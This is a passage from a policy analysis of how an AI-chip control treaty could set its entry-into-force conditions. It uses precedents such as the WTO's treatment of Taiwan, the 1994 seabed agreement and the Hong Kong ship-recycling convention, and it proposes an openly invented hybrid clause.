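The drafters of the test ban treaty also faced a recognition dispute in 1996. Their formula for the required parties began with membership of the Conference on Disarmament. Yugoslavia had broken up but was still formally a member, with a seat that the Conference let nobody use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that several members did not accept the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, as the sole successor.

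Listing Yugoslavia as a required party might have meant that every state that signed the treaty formally recognized the new republic. The drafters therefore added the condition about taking part in the 1996 session, which Yugoslavia could not meet, so the treaty did not have to mention the dispute.

That solution weakened the treaty very little, because nobody expected Yugoslavia to test a nuclear weapon. Leaving Taiwan out of a chip agreement, however, would exclude the largest producer. The same technique may still be useful for including Taiwan, if drafters can find a neutral condition that it meets.

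### Customs territories and fishing entities

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has such a condition in Article XII of its founding agreement, which opens membership to any state or "separate customs territory possessing full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, which are the islands it governs. Members only had to agree that Taiwan ran its own trade policy. A note to the agreement defines "country" to include a customs territory, so the rest of the text needed no rewriting.

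Taiwan has the same obligations in the World Trade Organization as a member state. It must keep its tariffs within agreed limits, treat other members' goods equally and accept rulings in trade disputes. It has also brought cases against Canada and India.

Taiwan's consent has also counted towards bringing an agreement into force. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, on customs procedures, needed acceptance by two-thirds of WTO members to take effect. Taiwan accepted it in 2015, and its acceptance counted the same as any other member's. The agreement took effect in February 2017. This is probably the closest precedent for what a chip agreement would need.

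But Beijing obtained a condition in return. Taiwan applied to join the WTO's predecessor in January 1990, and in 1992 that body's council recorded an understanding that China should join first. China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, three weeks before Taiwan. The same condition would be a much bigger problem in a chip agreement that needed Taiwan, because the agreement could not start until China had joined too, whatever China's share of production.

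Fisheries bodies use a different term. A 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks applies also to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas", a phrase that governments wrote with Taiwan's large fleet in mind. The 2000 convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific turned the phrase into a form of membership:

1. A fishing entity delivers a written instrument to the depositary, New Zealand, agreeing to be bound by the "regime established by this Convention".
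2. Thirty days later it must comply with the convention's obligations, and it can take part in the commission's decisions.
3. If it has a dispute with a member that they cannot settle, either side can take it to binding arbitration.

The annex that sets this out applies only for the convention's purposes. Taiwan accepts the regime without becoming a party to the treaty, and its boats come under the commission's catch limits, satellite tracking and observers. However, the commission's rules on boarding and inspecting ships at sea apply between Taiwan and a member state only after that state notifies the commission that it wants them to. A chip agreement that relied on inspectors from particular countries might need a similar opt-in.

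Copying the fishing clause word for word would be a mistake. It lets a fishing entity join only after the convention has entered into force, so Taiwan's consent could not have helped bring the convention into force. The drafters of a chip agreement would have to remove that restriction.

Nuclear inspections in Taiwan show that monitoring can continue without diplomatic recognition. The IAEA has dealt with Beijing as the government of China since 1971, but it has kept inspecting nuclear material in Taiwan under agreements that also involve the United States. Beijing has tolerated this for decades, presumably because it prefers inspections to leaving the material unmonitored. It might come to accept inspections of Taiwan's fabs for the same reason if it wanted a chip agreement badly enough.

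### Pax Silica: support without a signature

Pax Silica, the American-led effort to make AI supply chains less dependent on China, shows how governments handle Taiwan's status when Beijing is not involved. Seven states signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The State Department's advance list of participants omitted Taiwan. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, later insisted that Taiwan had been "at the table" for the talks on manufacturing and semiconductors (Taipei Times, 2025).

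Taiwan gave its formal support in a separate document, a joint statement it signed with the United States on 27 January 2026. In it, the two agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration". Lin (2026), in *Lai*, notes that the statement did not mention whether Taiwan would become a signatory. Helberg had said in December that Taiwan's signing would depend on agreeing a text that suited it.

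A Taiwanese deputy minister attended the second summit in June, but Taiwan was still a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). In November ten governments signed a follow-up, the San Francisco Declaration. It proposes working groups on supply chains and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU are not among the signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

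Taiwan did this in 2016, when it issued a statement of support for an American-backed declaration on exports of armed drones. The American Institute in Taiwan's *AIT Welcomes Taiwan’s Statement of Support for Joint Declaration* praised the statement as the act of a responsible exporter. The institute serves as an unofficial embassy because the United States has no formal diplomatic ties with Taiwan either.

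Taiwan has its own reasons to take part. After the June summit, its foreign ministry said that working on supply chains with the United States and other partners would help widen the island's international space. Taiwan can also expect some help from other chip producers, since the United States, Japan and South Korea jointly backed its "meaningful participation in appropriate international organizations" in September 2025 (Taipei Times 2025). Taipei might therefore accept an awkward name in exchange for a real role in a chip agreement.

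Pax Silica is a weak model for an entry-into-force clause, though. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Endorsing its principles commits Taiwan to even less. It is also discouraging that Taiwan has not signed the declaration, even though it has no legal force and China is not in the group. The public record does not show whether the obstacle is Taiwan's status or the declaration's wording.

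A binding parallel agreement would be stronger. The United States and Taiwan signed one on trade in 2023 through their unofficial offices. A chip agreement could treat Taiwan's output as covered once Taiwan had accepted the same limits and inspections in a similar side agreement. But Taiwan would then have duties without a vote, and it would owe them only to the United States, which China might doubt would enforce them evenly.

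### Would a test of territory or control help?

Drafters could try to avoid the question by describing factories instead of states, for example by counting a fab's output for "the Party on whose territory" it stands. This is the riskiest wording, because Beijing considers Taiwan its territory and could claim TSMC's output once it ratified the agreement.

A test of control is safer. For example:

> This Agreement enters into force 12 months after the authorities that license exports from, and can admit inspectors to, fabs producing at least 60 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers have delivered their written consent to be bound.

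This invented clause assigns the wafers correctly, because only the authorities in Taipei can do either of those things for fabs in Taiwan. But an official in Taipei must sign the consent under some title, and a depositary must accept it. If the UN Secretary-General were the depositary, he would almost certainly refuse. When Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2007, the UN returned its papers, citing the 1971 decision on China's seat.

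A different depositary would avoid that refusal. The WTO's Director-General receives consents to its agreements, and New Zealand does so for the tuna convention. The agreement could also name several depositaries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has three, and Taiwan ratified it in 1970 by depositing its papers in Washington. When China joined in 1992, it declared that ratification "illegal and null and void". The objection did little damage because the treaty did not need Taiwan's ratification to be in force. If a chip agreement did need it, the same objection could put the agreement's legal existence in doubt.

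Drafters could go further and make entry into force depend on a fact, such as inspectors working in fabs that account for 60 percent of output. Taiwan's authorities would then have to consent only to the inspections, not to the treaty. They would do so under a separate arrangement that they could presumably end, and they would have no other obligations to the treaty's members.

A criterion based on control therefore solves the counting problem but only hides the problem of consent. That still has some value, because Beijing can accept a technical phrase more easily than a name. The most promising version would apply the WTO's test of autonomy to chip exports, add the tuna convention's proviso that the term has no wider meaning, and send consents to a depositary outside the UN. If China is to be a member, its negotiators need to accept all of this before signature. Without China, the clause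 would be easier to agree on, but each member would have to weigh Beijing's likely retaliation.

### Who can bind Dutch lithography exports

The Dutch government could not make every promise about EUV machines that a chip agreement might require, because only the EU can set trade policy. In the Werner case of 1995, the EU's Court of Justice held that limits on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses are part of trade policy, even when a government imposes them for security reasons.

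The EU and its member states share control over exports. An EU regulation lists the goods that need an export licence in every member state, and national authorities decide on each application. Member states can also add their own controls on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. Dutch officials can therefore already block the export of a particular machine, but a treaty commitment to refuse sales to all countries outside the treaty would probably need the EU's consent too. Inspections inside ASML's plant would also involve Dutch powers, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

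The usual solution is a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states both join. Pax Silica followed that pattern, though it had no legal need to. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, and the European Commission both signed on 23 June 2026. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) says that the Commission signed "on behalf of the EU". *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch had waited to move with their European partners. Some lists, including the Stimson Center's from April, had already counted the Netherlands, which attended the launch without signing.

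The Netherlands did not give up control to the United States by joining Pax Silica. Sjoerdsma was in Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, and had said in May that "every country is responsible for its own laws", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. An agreement that left out the Dutch and relied on American jurisdiction over ASML's parts would start with a serious dispute.

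Mixed agreements can be very slow because the EU often waits until all its members have ratified. Its trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, still lacked some national ratifications nine years later. A chip agreement that waited for all 27 members would give each of them a veto, including France, which makes no lithography machines and was one of the loudest critics of Pax Silica. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) relays a Euronews report that France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", though the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which had reason to stress the split.

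The Paris Agreement shows how to avoid this. The EU ratified it in October 2016 with only seven of its members, and the others followed. A chip agreement could likewise require the EU and the Netherlands and let the rest join later. The EU's consent would also help cover German optics and lasers, because its agreements bind member states on matters within its powers.

### Counting the EU once

When the EU and its members both join a treaty, a count of ratifications could include the same countries twice. Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol prevents this by providing that an instrument from a regional organisation "shall not be counted as additional to" those of its member states. Article 21 of the Paris Agreement has the same rule. In October 2016 the seven ratifying member states' emissions counted towards the 55 percent of global emissions needed for the agreement to enter into force, and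 the EU's own ratification added nothing to that total or to the number of parties.

The result was the same under the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, although the EU accepted it for all its members at once. The EU's single instrument of acceptance counted as 28, the number of member states at the time.

Pax Silica has no such rule. Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* lists 24 signatories after the June summit, including the EU as well as Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden. Kyoto's rule would not count the EU in addition to its members, so the total would be 23. The total had reached 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. The double counting does no harm in Pax Silica because nothing depends on the total, but a treaty that needed 24 ratifications and counted them this way would have taken effect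 one ratification too early.

Kyoto's rule would not be quite enough for chips, because it does not make a member state's share depend on the EU's consent. The Dutch share of EUV machines would count in full once the Netherlands ratified, even if the EU had not yet joined and the Dutch could not lawfully promise to restrict exports. The EU could also join without the Netherlands. Drafters could provide that the EUV share counts only once, and only after both have ratified.

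The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement also require a regional organisation to declare which of the treaty's subjects fall within its powers. In a chip agreement, the EU should make that declaration when it ratifies, and specify who licenses exports and who admits inspectors to ASML's plant.

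## Can a named list and a production criterion be combined?

A treaty can name some of the states it needs and use production shares to identify the others. For chips, this would let drafters choose the easier method for each state. No reasonable threshold would make China a required party, so drafters who want it to be one have to name it. Taiwan is hard to name, but almost any threshold for the most advanced logic chips would make it a required party.

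### Four kinds of hybrid

The simplest way to combine them is to apply a criterion once to produce a list, then use only the list. Annex 2 of the test ban treaty was drawn up this way, as was a list in the 1953 Opium Protocol, which restricted opium to medical and scientific uses. Governments agreed that only countries that had exported opium in 1950 could continue to export it, and UNODC's *United Nations Opium Conference* (1953) names the seven that qualified: Bulgaria, Greece, India, Iran, Turkey, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

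That list determined which states could export opium, but one of its rules would also suit an entry-into-force clause. A state that stopped producing opium for export could leave the list, though it could never return. A chip agreement could similarly let a state that had closed its fabs stop being a required party. The protocol entered into force in March 1963, according to the United Nations' *Protocol for Limiting and Regulating the Cultivation of the Poppy Plant*, so the 1950 figures were thirteen years old by then.

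Drafters can also name a core of states and require the other states that join to account for a set share of production. The NPT came close to this when it required ratification by three named states and any 40 other signatories before it took effect. A chip agreement could replace the 40 with a share of output. The named core would cover states that matter for reasons other than their current output.

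Another approach sets separate quotas for different kinds of state, as the cocoa agreements did for exporters and importers. If a group has more members than its quota requires, no single member has a veto. For example, a rule that requires any five of eight producers can still be met if three refuse.

Finally, a strict condition can loosen after a deadline, as working paper 334 proposed for the test ban. Governments that want all their rivals to join get a few years to persuade them, and one refusal cannot hold up the treaty forever.

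### Seabed mining: seven investors, five of them developed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an International Seabed Authority to govern mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Objections to the convention's mining rules came mainly from industrialised countries, according to the United Nations, and in July 1994 governments adopted a separate agreement that changed the rules.

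According to CIL's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, the agreement needed 40 states to enter into force, including at least seven from a defined group of seabed investors, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries.

The definition of the investor group was itself a hybrid. It came from a resolution that a United Nations conference adopted in April 1982, and it had two parts:

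1. It named eleven states whose companies or agencies were exploring the seabed: Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.
2. It also admitted any developing state that had spent at least $30 million on exploration before 1 January 1985, either directly or through its companies. The state certified the spending itself.

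The 1985 cutoff was more than two and a half years away when governments adopted the resolution, so a developing country still had time to spend enough to join the group. That was reasonable for an industry that needed investment. In a chip agreement, a future cutoff would encourage states to expand production to gain a veto.

The definition also treated the named states differently. According to a United Nations record, a delegate at the 1982 conference complained that Soviet companies would qualify only if the Soviet Union signed the convention. Companies from eight other states, most of them Western, could qualify if just one of the eight signed. China would probably look for similar differences in a chip agreement.

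The dates in Overheid.nl's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* show how states met the conditions.

| Date | State that joined | States so far | Developed investors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1994 | Germany | 4 | 1 |
| 13 January 1995 | Italy | 11 | 2 |
| 14 August 1995 | Samoa | 40 | 2 |
| 11 April 1996 | France | 48 | 3 |
| 20 June 1996 | Japan | 55 | 4 |
| 28 June 1996 | Netherlands | 62 | 5 |

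The requirement for 40 states was easier to meet than the requirement for developed investors. Sixteen states joined on a single day in July 1995 under a simplified procedure for states that had already ratified the 1982 convention. After Samoa became the 40th, it took another ten and a half months for the last three developed investors needed to join. The agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996, exactly two years after its adoption.

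Only six of the eleven named states had joined by then: Germany, Italy, India, France, Japan and the Netherlands. So the seventh investor must have come from outside the named eleven, probably China or South Korea, which had both joined earlier in 1996. If the group had been a closed list, the agreement would have had to wait until Russia joined in March 1997.

The United States has signed the agreement but never consented to be bound by it, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. This did not stop the agreement from taking effect, because only five of the developed countries in the group had to join, and the group included nine even without counting Russia.

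The agreement also had a deadline, but it worked in the opposite way to the one in working paper 334. From 16 November 1994, states that had supported the text applied it provisionally unless they opted out. If too few investors had joined by 16 November 1998, provisional application would have ended, however many other states had joined, and the agreement would not have started without the investors. The prospect of losing the new rules gave countries that liked them a reason to commit. The United States took part in the Seabed Authority during this period, and the United Nations' *Law of the Sea Information Circular* records that the Authority later extended the United States' provisional membership to November 1998.

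The seabed agreement is an encouraging precedent, but it addressed an easier problem. When Russia joined, it noted that commercial mining was not expected to begin for another ten to fifteen years, so a missing investor did little immediate harm. The investors were also roughly interchangeable, unlike chip producers. A quota of any five of the six main chip-producing states could leave out the Netherlands and its EUV machines.

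### Ship recycling: three conditions, three different states

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships. It needed to cover both the countries where owners register ships and the countries that dismantle them, and these are mostly different. CIL's *2009 Hong Kong International Convention* gives three conditions, all of which had to hold 24 months before the convention took effect:

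1. At least 15 states had joined.
2. Their fleets made up at least 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage.
3. Their combined recycling volume, counting each state's busiest year in the previous ten, equalled at least 3 percent of their own fleets' tonnage.

A different state completed each condition. India completed the membership condition in November 2019 as the fifteenth state to join, according to IMO (2019). Seatrade Maritime reported that Bangladesh then completed the recycling condition and Liberia the tonnage condition. Both deposited their papers on 26 June 2023.

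| Date | States | Share of world tonnage | Recycling volume as a share of members' fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 10 | 23.16% | 0.57% |
| November 2019, India joins | 15 | Just over 30% | Below 3% |
| 26 June 2023, Bangladesh and Liberia join | 22 | 45.81% | 3.31% |
| 26 June 2025, entry into force | 24 | 57.15% | No longer needed |

The figures for early 2019 come from the IMO, those for 2023 from the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023), and those for 2025 from the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*.

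Five countries, Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey, did more than 98 percent of the world's ship recycling in 2019. India and Turkey could not meet the condition by themselves, so the convention needed at least one of the other three. Bangladesh had passed a law in 2018 giving itself five years to prepare, and Norway had paid for about $4 million of training and legal work there since 2015. Outside help like this may do more than any treaty wording to bring in a pivotal state.

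The recycling requirement grew with the members' fleets, so a state with many ships could delay the convention by joining it. Lloyd's Register's *Bangladesh puts sub-continent on notice* (2023) cites a commentator who said in 2019 that Liberia supported the convention but had held off joining for this reason.

Judging by the IMO's numbers, Liberia seems to have been right to be careful. The members' recycling volume of 23.8 million gross tons was 3.31 percent of their fleets, which implies fleets of about 720 million gross tons and a requirement of 21.6 million. Liberia's ships accounted for roughly 7 million of that requirement. If the members had already held 57 percent of world tonnage, as they did two years later, they would have needed about 27 million and fallen short.

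China stopped scrapping foreign ships before the convention took effect. The shipping specialist Nikos Mikelis warned that this could make the recycling condition harder to meet, according to TradeWinds' *Beijing poses capacity conundrum for Hong Kong Convention*. The ten-year window reduced this problem.

A chip agreement should avoid linking its conditions in this way. For example, if it required members to make enough HBM for their own processors, Taiwan's ratification could leave that condition unmet after the other members had met it.

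### An illustrative clause

The following clause is invented for illustration. It combines a named core, separate production thresholds and a condition that loosens after five years.

> 1. This Agreement enters into force 12 months after the following have consented to be bound:
> (a) China and the United States; and
> (b) participants that together made at least 60 per cent of world output in 2025 of each of these products: leading-edge logic wafers, EUV lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory.
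>
> 2. A participant is a State, or a separate customs territory that controls its own exports of these products. Output counts for the participant in whose fabs or plants it was made.
>
> 3. An expert panel appointed by the negotiating governments shall certify each participant's shares before signature. Annex A lists them, and they do not change.
>
> 4. If paragraph 1 has not been met five years after adoption, those that have consented may remove one missing State or one missing threshold from it. This requires a three-quarters majority that includes every consenting State named in paragraph 1(a).
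>
> 5. Paragraphs 2 to 4 apply from the adoption of this Agreement.

An annex would define the three products and settle details such as the EU's role in Dutch exports. The clause names China and the United States because an agreement on AI chips would mean little to either without the other, and their production shares do not reflect this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea become required parties because each produces more than 40 percent of one of the products, so a 60 percent threshold for that product cannot be met without them.

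The clause does not provide for a body to recalculate the shares regularly, but old figures matter less when the members can remove an outdated threshold after five years.

### How the designs perform in five situations

The next table compares the illustrative clause with two simpler designs, a list and a criterion. The list names Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and China, and has no fallback. The criterion names no states and uses only the three 60 percent thresholds, with shares that are recalculated every three years from the latest output.

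| Situation | Named list | Production criterion | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's supply chain | Works, but six states have a veto | Fails: could start without the United States or China | Works, but five states have a veto |
| Half of leading-edge logic moves to the United States | Works | Partly fails: could start without Taiwan | Works |
| China makes its own EUV machines and HBM | Works | Fails: could start without China | Works |
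| One required state refuses | Fails: no way round the refusal | Fails until that state's share falls | Delayed for up to five years |
| Output collapses | Could fail permanently after a war | Copes with war, slowly, but early cuts can undo it | Copes with early cuts; a war could delay it for five years |

Given today's supply chain, the criterion requires only Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to join. Those three could bring the agreement into force while both leading AI powers stayed outside it.

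Suppose production shifted so that the United States made 50 percent of leading-edge logic, Taiwan 35, South Korea 10 and other states 5. The United States and South Korea would then meet the criterion's 60 percent threshold without Taiwan, and 40 percent of production could stay outside the agreement. The hybrid would still require Taiwan because it uses 2025 shares. That is useful while Taiwan has 35 percent, but both the hybrid and the list would still require Taiwan if its share fell to 5 percent.

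If China came to make 20 percent of the world's EUV machines and 20 percent of its HBM, it would still be well short of a veto under the criterion. It would also no longer depend on members for those products, so a ban on selling to it would have little effect. This is the criterion's worst failure, because the agreement would not require the state that could damage it most from outside. The list and the hybrid avoid this only because their drafters thought to name China. Neither would require India, for example, if India unexpectedly became self-sufficient instead.

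With a named list, one listed state's refusal is enough to keep the agreement from entering into force, as the test ban treaty shows. The hybrid could enter into force without China after five years, but only if the United States had joined and agreed to go ahead. If the Netherlands refused, the members could remove the lithography threshold, but they might prefer to keep waiting because going ahead without the Netherlands would cut much of their leverage over fabs elsewhere.

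The hybrid would fail if both China and the United States refused to join, because the fallback can remove only one of them. This could happen if each waited for the other. A version that could remove both would take effect more easily, but it would no longer assure either country that its rival was bound.

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, a named list would still require Taiwan to ratify. If the war also left no government able to ratify for it, the agreement could never take effect. The hybrid would have the same problem for up to five years, until members removed the logic threshold. A production criterion alone would work better, because Taiwan's share would fall at the next recalculation.

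Voluntary cuts cause more trouble for the criterion. Suppose states that make 70 of every 100 wafers have ratified, and they halve their output early, while they wait for the lithography threshold to be met. They now make 35 wafers out of 65, or 54 percent, and no longer meet the logic threshold. Their early cuts would give a veto to states that had neither ratified nor cut. Counting each state's highest annual output in recent years, as the Hong Kong Convention does, would largely prevent this. The hybrid avoids it by using a fixed year. A threshold set as a fixed number of wafers would also work if it counted past output, but if it counted new output, a deep enough cut could make it impossible to meet even if every state ratified.

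The hybrid handles these five situations well, but this is only modest evidence in its favour because the clause was written with them in mind. It might do worse if the technology changed. If chipmakers found a way to make the best processors without EUV or HBM, two of its three thresholds would give vetoes to states that no longer mattered much, and the fallback could remove only one.

### The cost of complexity

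A list requires governments to agree on names. The illustrative clause also requires them to agree on three definitions, three percentages, a reference year, a panel, a description that fits Taiwan and a voting rule. Each is one more thing to argue about, and a state that wanted to delay the talks could dispute any of them.

The two precedents suggest that the number of conditions is not the main problem. Both treaties had three-part conditions, but states met the seabed agreement's in under two years and took fourteen to meet the Hong Kong Convention's. Turner (2023), in *Hong Kong Convention on Ship Recycling to enter into force in 2025*, calls the Hong Kong criteria "unusually stringent". The slow part of the Hong Kong process was bringing in the main recycling countries, whose yards needed expensive improvements, while many of the seabed agreement's members were already applying it provisionally.

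Complexity does more harm when the parts of a clause affect one another in ways the drafters did not expect, as happened with Liberia's fleet. The illustrative clause's voting rule has this problem. Forty small states with no fabs could supply most of the three-quarters majority needed to drop China, and South Korea, which had ratified expecting China to be bound, could do nothing about it. Drafters could let South Korea withdraw after such a vote, but that would leave the HBM threshold unmet, so they would need another rule to handle that.

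The clause would at least be simple to apply, because the shares would already be in an annex. The depositary would check two names and add up three columns. A parliament could see which states the agreement needed almost as easily as it could from a list of names.

Negotiators could simplify the clause by naming the Netherlands in place of the EUV threshold and South Korea in place of the HBM threshold. With fixed 2025 shares, this would not change whom the clause requires. It would remove two definitions and two sets of production figures, leaving leading-edge logic as the only product to count. South Korea and the Netherlands might object to being singled out, but China and the United States would be on the same list. The logic threshold is worth keeping because it lets the agreement require Taiwan without listing it beside China as a state.
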